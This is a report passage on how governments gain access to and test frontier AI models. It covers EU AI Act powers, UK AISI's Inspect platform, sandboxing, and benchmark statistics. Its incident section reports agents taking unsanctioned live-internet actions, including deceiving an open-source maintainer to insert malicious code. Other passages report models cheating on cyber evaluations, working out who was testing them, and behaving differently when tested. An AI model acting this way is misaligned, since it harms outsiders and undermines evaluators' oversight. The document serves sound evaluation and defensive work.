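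Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The EU's legal power

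The EU's 2024 AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The Commission has been able to enforce this power since 2 August 2026.

According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the AI Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks at Union level", particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

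The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Its request must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for failing to provide access. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.

The Act mentions APIs and source code but does not specify how deep evaluators' access should go. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives them extensive access. The Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can require the company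 to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. The developer must not impose technical or other constraints that "materially impede" a proper evaluation, which would probably rule out supplying only a version that refuses the test questions. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026,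 *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The Commission began with a milder power, the formal request for information. The AI Office sent developers its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that some questions concerned security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and others concerned copyright and training data.

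These were requests for answers and documents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October and that the requests did not imply that any company had broken the law. By then there was no public sign that the AI Office had used Article 92 to evaluate a model. Nobody yet knows how a developer would respond to a demand for its weights.

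### Whether access should be voluntary

Voluntary access can be fast. In April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, British ministers cited UK AISI's test of it in their *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, warning companies that the model was substantially better at cyberattacks than any other the institute had assessed. The European Commission was still reading replies seven weeks after it sent its questions. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission had written to more than 30 companies and can investigate a systemic risk without waiting for such replies. But consulting the AI Board, drafting a reasoned request and setting a deadline take time, while a developer can release a model to millions of people in a day.

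De Zoete told MPs that his institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represent industry-wide jumps in capability. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, also credited collaboration with industry for letting his centre expand its work. Companies may also share more technical detail with evaluators they trust. The AI Security Institute has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that goes beyond testing finished models. A developer's engineer can also save evaluators weeks by pointing out that the model was misconfigured for a test, which someone answering a legal demand through the company's lawyers may not volunteer. Still, both directors run offices that need the companies' goodwill, so neither could easily say in public that it was inadequate.

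In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This is a sensible way to regulate a hospital's diagnostic tool, but it does little for pre-release testing, because the model is not yet in use.

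The case for legal access is that a company can't withdraw it. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that access to models would become "mandatory" where necessary, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI can't compel any developer to share a model and that only legislation could change this. But they mostly advise the institute to depend less on early access by supporting British testing firms and doing more research.

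A law offers less protection when another state restricts access. If the US repeated its June order while the Commission was demanding the same model, Anthropic would have to disobey one of them. The Commission could fine the company or keep the model off the European market, but it could not force the US government to release it. The AI Act also probably would not apply to a model like Mythos 5.1 while its developer offered it only to organisations in the US. The Commission's legal power is therefore most secure for models already on sale in Europe, but early warning depends on testing models before they go on sale there.

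Governments can use both routes. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos before the Commission's powers took effect, and a company that knows the Commission can demand its weights may be readier to offer an API. The larger constraint in Brussels may be staff. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety at the time of Virkkunen's remarks. The think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

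## Building a safe test platform

Once a developer gives an office access to a model, the office needs somewhere to test it. A chatbot that only answers questions can do little damage during a test, but an agent that runs commands can delete files, leak secrets or attack unrelated computers. Evaluators have to give the agent enough freedom to show what it can do without letting it harm anyone. UK AISI has published much of its platform for others to copy. In July 2026, it also learned what can happen when a platform gives agents too much freedom.

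### The five layers of the Engineering Playbook

UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook in June 2026, after two years of building the tools it describes. The free guide divides an evaluation platform into five layers, called Evaluate, Isolate, Connect, Run and Scale, and links to the code that UK AISI has made public. An office can adopt one layer without the others. UK AISI wrote that teams usually build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it.

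Evaluation software gives tasks to a model and scores the results. UK AISI uses Inspect, its own open-source toolkit. The software has to work with models from different companies, support agent tasks as well as simple questions, and let someone else repeat the test. It also needs well-written tasks and an engineer to maintain them. Without a common framework, each researcher writes a separate script, and a difference between two models' scores may come from the scripts rather than the models.

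The **Isolate** layer keeps the agent contained. Its main tool is the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's commands run. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: restricting the tools an agent may use, preventing it from breaking out onto the host computer, and controlling what it can reach over a network. An office has to set all three, because an agent in a strong sandbox can still do harm through an open internet connection.

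The toolkit offers a choice of sandboxes. Without this isolation, an agent that misunderstands a task could wipe the office's own files. The toolkit uses containers for ordinary tests, which separate a program from the rest of a computer but share the computer's operating system. For high-risk tests it uses virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer with its own operating system and are harder to break out of. At UK AISI, a senior official and a technical lead decide case by case how dangerous each test is.

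A sandbox can also reveal too much to the agent inside it. In April 2026, UK AISI reported an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This compromises secrecy and could make the test results less reliable, since a model might behave better if it can tell that a government is testing it.

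**Connect** sits between the researchers and the companies whose models they use. It needs a central gateway that holds the office's access keys, records each request and limits spending. Without one, staff would probably share keys, nobody could trace who sent which request, and an agent stuck in a loop could spend a month's budget overnight. The gateway also gives security staff one place to cut off a model in an emergency.

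**Run** is the researcher's workplace, with a machine, data, computing power and a way to turn an experiment into a working application. Without it, someone may test an agent on a laptop full of official documents. Run mostly needs ordinary IT security, such as separate accounts and narrow permissions. In July 2026 UK AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations. This is a good habit, because a capable agent under test may find the same mistakes.

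**Scale** lets an office host the largest open-weight models itself. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, has 1,362 nodes, each with four Nvidia chips and around 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, so engineers would have to split the model across at least two nodes. UK AISI has used Isambard-AI for research, including a study of poisoned training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. An office without such a machine can rent one, or use a commercial host for questions that aren't secret.

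### How a test runs in Inspect

An Inspect test has a dataset of tasks, a solver that sets out how the model attempts them, and a scorer that grades the result. Suppose an office wants to know whether an agent can do simple bookkeeping. One task in its dataset is to add up a library's twelve monthly electricity bills. The dataset also contains the correct answer, £14,460, and a file of the bills for Inspect to copy into the sandbox.

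The solver sends the model the question and tells it that it may use one tool, which runs Python code. The model replies with a short program to add up the bills. Inspect passes the program into the sandbox and runs it. The program cannot read the pound signs in the file, so Inspect returns an error message to the model. The model sends a corrected program, receives the total and submits £14,460 as its answer.

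The scorer compares the answer with the one in the dataset and marks it correct if they match. For an essay or a long conversation, the scorer could be another model with a marking guide. Inspect then saves a log of the question, settings, model's replies, commands, their outputs and the score.

The log is most useful when something goes wrong. If a second model fails the same task, an evaluator can use the log to check whether the model added incorrectly or the file never reached the sandbox.

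The model runs outside the sandbox, on the developer's servers or the office's own. Inspect also runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. A test can therefore use a model hosted in California even if the sandbox has no internet connection. The sandbox's output comes back to Inspect, and UK AISI acknowledges that a future agent might use this route to attack Inspect's own code. It says it is considering defences.

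### Who uses Inspect and what they can reuse

The British government released Inspect, a platform for AI safety evaluations, to the public on 10 May 2024. Its announcement, *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), called Inspect the first such platform from a state-backed body and invited companies, universities and other governments to use it.

CAISI is the best-documented government user outside Britain. UK AISI helped it adopt the sandboxing tools for its own tests of agents. In its Playbook announcement, UK AISI also mentioned "other government institutions" that use Inspect and the sandboxes, but didn't name or count them, so it is unclear how widely governments use Inspect.

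Two independent evaluation organisations have also adopted Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, saying that some of the features would have taken it months to build. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, built its cloud evaluation platform on top of Inspect. Both examples come from UK AISI's announcement, which probably would not have included an organisation that tried Inspect and disliked it. But replacing working software takes effort, so Apollo's decision is reasonably good evidence that Inspect saves work.

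A small new institute can reuse most of the software. Inspect Evals, a companion collection, has more than 200 evaluations of coding, reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. The institute can also use the sandboxes, the guidance on choosing between them, and Inspect Scout and Transect, UK AISI's open-source tools for reading long transcripts. It would still have to write tests for its own languages and public services, hire staff, and get access to unreleased models.

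A shared tool can also spread an error to every institute that uses it. Suppose a model answers 240 of 300 questions correctly, but a faulty scorer rejects 30 of the correct answers because they contain a currency sign. Three institutes that use this scorer would all report 70% instead of 80%. Their matching results would look like confirmation, although all three contain the same error.

Tasks can have faults too. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a published task contains a loophole, everyone who downloads it gets the loophole. A security flaw in Inspect would likewise put many offices at risk at once.

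These are reasons to check a shared tool, but not to give it up. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect, so an error in it is more likely to be noticed than one in a private script, and everyone can install the same correction. An institute can guard against such errors without much work by grading a sample of answers by hand and rerunning a few important tests with independently written code.

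### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a security challenge, such as finding protected data. The institute tested seven models in 122 runs. It used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems, but gave them open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

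AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs, directed at real people and organisations. The counts below for the five other models, and for Mythos 5 runs with such actions, were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
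| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

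Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these figures are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained line of activity. That agent left accounts and materials online, which later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The institute also could not establish whether or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

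The institute had given the agents an open internet connection, so they did not need to break out of their sandboxes and, as Scientific American also reported, did not do so. The institute's staff had judged this an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by their own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Another mistake was a faulty prompt, which in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. The institute also had not told agents to leave real people alone. The faulty prompt can't explain all of the misbehavior, since it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

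The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual data transfers until the morning of the 28th. Within an hour of that alert, staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the agents as they worked.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes. It would restrict internet access more tightly and require staff to justify it for each test. It would monitor runs in real time and be able to block actions. It would design evaluations assuming that a capable agent may exceed its instructions, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. By 1 October the institute had made these changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building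 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the US, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), dated 16 October, recommends ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting and handling such incidents during AI training and evaluation.

The three changes address the causes that UK AISI identified, but so far the public has only the institute's own account of both. The institute said in its incident report that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which would justify more confidence.

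A secure test can still be inaccurate. Help Net Security reported that in the December tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines. This endangered nobody outside the range, but it made the challenge easier than the designers had intended. The institute had also switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well inside the virtual machines. Evaluators may have to give up some realism for containment, and they should say so when they report the score.

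### A minimum set-up and its costs

A small team could start with the following version of the five layers.

| Layer | Minimum version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Inspect, some ready-made tests and a few of the team's own | Staff time; the software is free |
| Isolate | Containers for harmless tasks, virtual machines for risky ones, no internet access by default | An engineer to configure and check them |
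| Connect | One gateway with a log, a spending limit and an off switch | Developers' charges for using their models |
| Run | A separate cloud account with no official data | Cloud computing and storage |
| Scale | Rented or borrowed machines, only when a test needs them | Computing time |

Staff would probably be the largest expense. UK AISI has advertised technical jobs paying from £65,000 to £145,000. At those rates, a team of three would cost between £195,000 and £435,000 a year before pension contributions. The team could include an engineer to write tests, another to look after the platform and its security, and a specialist in whatever the office most needs to test.

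Using the models can cost much less. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In the December tests, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the median solution by GPT-6 Astra cost $429. Ten runs of each model at those prices would cost about $6,000. Prices vary between models, but at the GPT-6.2 Astra run's rate of about $2.30 per million tokens, 300 simple questions using 10,000 tokens each would cost about $7.

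Limiting how many tokens an agent may use can save money, but UK AISI has found that raising the limit changes how capable a model appears. A strict limit could therefore make a dangerous model look safe. A better way to save is to stop repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough. The institute's free tool optstop does this and uses the computing time for tasks whose results are still uncertain.

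Building difficult tests takes more resources than running them. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulated company network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and had help from an outside security company. A three-person team should begin with published tests and a few small ones of its own. It should leave cyberattack tests with internet access to larger offices until it can monitor every run and stop any of them at any hour.

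## Designing a benchmark test that others can repeat

Once a platform is running, an office can send a model a thousand questions overnight. Another office should be able to repeat the test from its written description and get the same result, apart from random variation. This is hard because a benchmark score depends on many small choices about prompts, tools and grading that the headline figure doesn't show.

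Two voluntary guidance documents explain how to make those choices. CAISI drafted NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, and released it on 30 January 2026 for two months of public comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network (NAAIMES) published its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It still cited AI 800-2 as an initial public draft, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

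The Network's guidance and NIST's draft agree on most of the steps, and the Network often refers readers to the draft for detail. The Network gives more specific advice on elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation". But NIST covers agents as well as language models, and devotes a third of its outline to analysing and reporting results. The Network leaves out agents, red-teaming, uplift studies, the building of new tests, and the interpretation of results. An office that followed only the Network's guidance could therefore produce a carefully documented score but have little help interpreting it.

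### Starting from the decision

An evaluation should begin with the decision that its result will inform. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) has published advice for offices short of time, computing power, access or expertise. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA recommends first establishing who will make which decision and what results would change the next step. The office then runs a light test to find out quickly whether a deeper one is justified.

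Suppose a customs agency is considering a model that assigns tariff codes to parcels from the sender's description of the goods. The agency will pay for a trial if the model gets at least 80% of the codes right. An evaluator starts with 30 descriptions. If the model gets 12 right, the agency can stop testing, because a model with a true accuracy of 80% would almost never score that low. If it gets 24 right, a full test is worthwhile, since its true accuracy could easily be above or below 80%. If the agency has already decided to run the trial whatever the score, the evaluator should spend the time on something else.

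UK AISI piloted a similar approach before its 2025 renaming. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing. Light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. If they show a worrying jump in ability, staff spend one to two weeks on a standard test, adapting prompts by hand and bringing in some expert red-teamers. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include uplift studies.

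A quick test gives better grounds for continuing an evaluation than for ending it. UK AISI had little confidence that its quick tests showed the best a model could do, and called it an open question how far they could replace deeper ones. If the customs agency stops too early, it misses a useful product, but an office testing whether a model can help someone make a toxin shouldn't conclude that it can't from a low score after an afternoon's work.

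### Defining the measurement and choosing a benchmark

The evaluator next writes down exactly what the test measures, called the "measurement construct". Here it might be the ability to choose the correct six-digit code from an honest description in English. Stating that this excludes spotting false descriptions makes it harder for the agency to cite a score of 85% later as evidence that the model catches smugglers. If the ability has parts, such as classifying textiles and classifying machinery, the Network advises measuring them separately.

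The evaluator then chooses a benchmark. The Network suggests first surveying public ones, including the collections that come with Inspect and with Moonshot, another evaluation toolkit. The evaluator should read some of the questions instead of relying on the benchmark's name, because a test called "trade reasoning" might contain economics puzzles.

A benchmark can also be too easy. If every recent model scores 97% or 98%, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish between them. A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret. A model's score of 80% looks poor if experienced customs officers get 98% of the same codes right, but rather good if they get 82%.

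Some questions don't suit a benchmark. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST's draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and describes them as less effective for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. Tariff codes meet these conditions fairly well. Whether a model's explanation would help an importer understand a decision is harder to mark automatically, so an evaluator may be tempted to leave it out. The Network warns about this pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score.

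### How the settings move a score

Before the main run, the evaluator fixes and records settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. Even at temperature zero, the same question can produce different answers, for instance because of how a company's servers group requests. The host also matters because two companies may run the same open-weight model with different limits on text length, or with the weights rounded to save memory. The Network warns that these copies can differ materially in capability.

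The invented figures below show how much settings could change the score on a customs test of 300 descriptions. Every row uses the same model, and each later row changes one setting from the first.

| Settings | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools, refusals count as wrong | 195 of 300 | 65% |
| Leave out 15 descriptions of chemicals and knives that the model refuses to classify | 195 of 285 | 68% |
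| Raise the token limit, so that 18 answers that had broken off are now complete and correct | 213 of 300 | 71% |
| Let the model search the tariff schedule | 225 of 300 | 75% |
| Allow five attempts and count a description if any attempt is right | 249 of 300 | 83% |

Only the last score passes the agency's 80% threshold, but the agency can't use it, because nobody at the parcel depot would know which of the five codes was right. But a hacker can usually see whether an attempt worked and keep trying until one does, so the score after several attempts may be the realistic one for a cyber test.

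Evaluators call this measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p each time, independently, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. But a model that averages 20% on a benchmark won't necessarily reach 67% in five attempts. Suppose it succeeds 40% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 20%, but its pass@5 is only 46%, and no number of attempts would take it past 50%. The evaluator has to run the extra attempts because pass@5 can't be calculated from the average alone.

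UK AISI reported in 2025 that success rates in cyber tasks were higher with larger evaluation budgets, and the Network now refers evaluators to that work. A cyber score therefore means very little without its token limit, and an office that can afford it should report the score at several limits. If success is still rising at the highest limit, the score is only a minimum for the model's ability.

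How an agency should score refusals depends on the decision the test will inform. If the agency wants to know how the released product will perform, it should count a refusal to classify a kitchen knife as a failure. A security office interested in the underlying model needs to test a version with reduced safeguards instead. Leaving refused questions out of the total is risky in both cases, because the remaining questions may be easier.

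### Eliciting a model's best performance

UK AISI has used five main methods of elicitation: rewriting prompts, adjusting settings such as temperature, giving the model extra training on similar tasks, working around its safeguards, and building "scaffolding", software that gives a model tools or sends it the same problem repeatedly. Its staff tried to match this effort to the risk. Concern about well-funded attackers justifies more specialised elicitation, whereas a test of what a beginner could do should use prompts like a beginner's.

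Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If an evaluator tries forty prompts on the same 300 questions and reports the best result, part of that result is luck. Evaluators can avoid this by tuning the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. The Network calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

The Network recommends three separate sets of questions as a starting point. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour by hand on two to five questions, tunes prompts and settings on 70–80% of the total, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Nobody looks at the final set until tuning is over.

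These proportions can waste questions. Keeping 20% of a 300-question benchmark for the final test leaves only 60 questions, which makes the result much less precise. The Network acknowledges that the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. If 50 are enough to find a good prompt, the evaluator should keep the other 245 or so for the final test.

When an office compares models, it should grade them all in the same way, but it doesn't have to give them the same prompt. A prompt that works well for one model may confuse another, and the second model's low score would then be a poor measure of its ability. But tailoring prompts can also favour one model. An office that spends three weeks on prompts for its own country's model and an afternoon on a foreign one will probably measure a gap between them even if they are equally capable. If the office records the hours spent, the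 number of prompts tried and the gain from each change, others can check whether it favoured one model.

### Scoring the answers and reading the logs

When another model judges long answers, the Network advises comparing that model's marks with human marks on a representative sample. Cohen's kappa can measure the agreement. The evaluator should also check whether the judge is too generous or too strict, because marking more answers doesn't average out a consistent bias.

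The Network mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses the human sample to correct the judge's overall score. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 answers and accepts 72%. People then mark a random 100 of those answers and accept 64, where the judge had accepted 70. The judge's score on the sample was six percentage points too high, so the simplest form of the correction subtracts six points from 72%, giving 66%. The office gets most of the benefit of human marking, though people read only a tenth of the answers.

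Reading transcripts catches errors that average scores don't show. The Network recommends starting with small runs and reading the transcripts of failures and other odd results before starting the full test. A model that scored zero may have given correct answers in the wrong format. A very high score also needs checking, because the model may have searched for the answers online, removed a failing check from its code, or found a solution file left in the sandbox. Software can scan thousands of transcripts for these patterns, but someone must check its findings.

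An office that hosts an open-weight model may load it with the wrong chat template and make it less capable without noticing. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. A 30-point gap means someone has made a mistake, though the error could be in the published score.

For others to repeat the test, the office must record the exact model version and host, the version of the test's code, the prompts, all the settings, and how it combined several attempts into one score. It should also keep the full logs of the model's answers and the judge's marks. Giving each version of the test a number also helps, because if the customs office removes ten faulty descriptions in November, a score from October was measured on a different test.

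### How certain a score is

A model that answers 8 of 10 questions correctly scores 80%, as does one that answers 240 of 300, but the second result is much more reliable. Confidence intervals show this difference in reliability. For k successes in n independent trials, statisticians can calculate an "exact" interval from the binomial distribution, without the usual bell-curve approximation.

The method finds the lowest and highest true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

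If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the interval for its true success rate runs from 44% to 97%. A model with a true rate of 44% would score 8 or more about one time in forty, and a model with a true rate of 97% would score 8 or fewer about one time in forty. When no trials succeed (k = 0), the lower limit is 0%, and when all of them succeed (k = n), the upper limit is 100%.

| Result | Score | Exact 95% interval |
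|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 12 of 30 | 40% | 23% to 59% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 48 of 60 | 80% | 68% to 89% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

The first row is a warning for security tests, because a model that fails 20 times in a row might still succeed about one time in six. The same calculation applies to an attack success rate. The two results from 30 descriptions also show why the customs agency could stop if 12 of the 30 answers were correct, but not if 24 were.

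When two models answer the same questions, evaluators should compare them question by question. Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 76% on the 300 descriptions. On 48 descriptions, only one model is right, A on 30 and B on 18. If the models were equally good, each would be right on about half of these 48. A was right on 62.5%, with an exact interval of about 47% to 76%. Since this interval includes 50%, A's four-point lead could be luck.

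The exact interval assumes that trials are independent, which they aren't when an evaluator repeats questions. Suppose a model attempts 30 questions ten times each, always solving the same 24 and always failing the other 6. That gives 240 successes in 300 attempts, but on only 30 different questions. For estimating how the model would do on similar questions it hasn't seen, the result is closer to 24 of 30, with an interval of 61% to 92%.

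NIST addressed this problem in another publication, AI 800-3, in February 2026. According to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-3 distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. In the example above, the benchmark accuracy is almost certainly 80%, while the generalized accuracy could be 65%. An agency buying a model to classify next year's parcels needs to know the generalized accuracy.

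NIST proposed analyzing benchmark scores with generalized linear mixed models, a form of regression that can separate a language model's ability from the difficulty of individual questions. In a test on 22 leading language models and three common benchmarks, NIST found that the method in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also estimates which questions are hardest. The method depends on correct assumptions about how the scores vary, so a small office without a statistician may do better to report a simple uncertainty interval and the number of distinct questions.

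### Comparing models on one scale

Percentages are awkward for comparing models that have taken different tests. A score of 60% on hard tasks may reflect more ability than 90% on easy ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with this by estimating an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each task on the same scale. CAISI uses a version with the following formula:

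P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ability − difficulty)/400))

When the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, the exponent is 0. Since 10^0 is 1, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. When the model's ability is 400 points above the task's difficulty, the exponent is −1, and the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. Elo ratings in chess use the same arithmetic to predict the result of a game from the difference between two players' ratings.

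The formula becomes simpler when written in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds = 10^((ability − difficulty)/400)

Adding 400 points to a model's ability therefore multiplies its odds of success by 10 on any task. If the model starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the first 400 points raise the odds to 10 to 1, the 91% above, and the next 400 raise them to 100 to 1, or 99%.

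To estimate the abilities, a computer searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. For example, a model attempts two tasks, of difficulty 1,000 and 1,400, and solves one. At an ability of 1,200, its chances are 76% on the easier task and 24% on the harder one. Its expected total is therefore one success, which matches the result, so 1,200 is the best estimate. An estimate from two tasks would be very uncertain, so a real one needs many more tasks and should come with an uncertainty interval.

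The same gap in ability between two models can look very different in percentages, depending on how hard the tasks are. Suppose one model is 400 points more able than another. On a task level with the weaker model, the weaker model has a 50% chance of success and the stronger one has a 91% chance. On a task 800 points above the weaker model, their chances are 1% and 9%. A benchmark of moderate tasks would therefore show a difference of 41 percentage points, while one of very hard tasks would show a difference of eight.

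However, the method gives each model a single ability score, which can hide the fact that one model is better at chemistry and another at programming. The zero point is arbitrary, so a rating of 1,200 has meaning only in relation to the other models and tasks. Weak elicitation and faulty marking also distort the estimate. Readers therefore need the separate test results as well as the overall scale.

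### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

A model's training data may include the benchmark's questions, a problem evaluators call contamination. The model can then repeat memorised answers, and its score will overstate how well it handles new problems. The best remedy is to keep the questions or answers private. An easier check is to write some new questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets 85% on the public set and 60% on the new one, the evaluator should distrust the first figure.

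NIST began offering private tests in July 2026 through its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme. Outside experts can submit datasets, and developers can submit models for testing on unseen data. The first tasks, for models that process images as well as text, cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported that NIST warned against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with few datasets.

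CAISI also developed a private chemistry benchmark, DualChem, with the company Scale AI, which unveiled it in October 2026. Experts wrote and reviewed 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone with harmful aims. Scale AI tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, while the best reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might be dangerous. These are Scale AI's own figures, and because the benchmark is private, others can't simply download the questions to check them.

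Private questions make a test harder to repeat, which is the main drawback of this remedy. An office can reduce the problem by publishing its method and a few retired questions, and by letting a trusted partner run the full set. The questions also become less private with use, because developers can log the ones they receive.

Stopping a model from recognising a test is harder. UK AISI found this when an agent worked out whose sandbox it was in. Evaluators can remove obvious clues, such as a file called "test_17", and make the tasks resemble real work. They can also search transcripts for mentions of being tested and report how often these occur. But the Network cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that how to measure this is still an open research question.

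Evaluators can partly check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running the same tasks with and without a statement that they are part of one. If the model refuses dangerous requests much more often with the statement, its ordinary score probably depends on whether it recognises that it is being tested. Similar refusal rates would be less informative, since the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

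### What benchmarks cannot show

Automated benchmarks measure how a model performs on a set of tasks. They don't measure how people use it, which matters for most questions about harm. A model may correctly describe how to carry out a laboratory procedure, but a beginner may not know what to ask, may misunderstand the answer, or may spill the sample. Conversely, a model that scores 50% could still greatly help someone who can recognise its mistakes. UK AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

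A Scale AI researcher told FedScoop that the company wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a language model. DualChem can show whether a model answers the benchmark's questions accurately, but it can't measure that uplift by itself, because uplift also depends on what the novice does with the answers and what they could have found without them.

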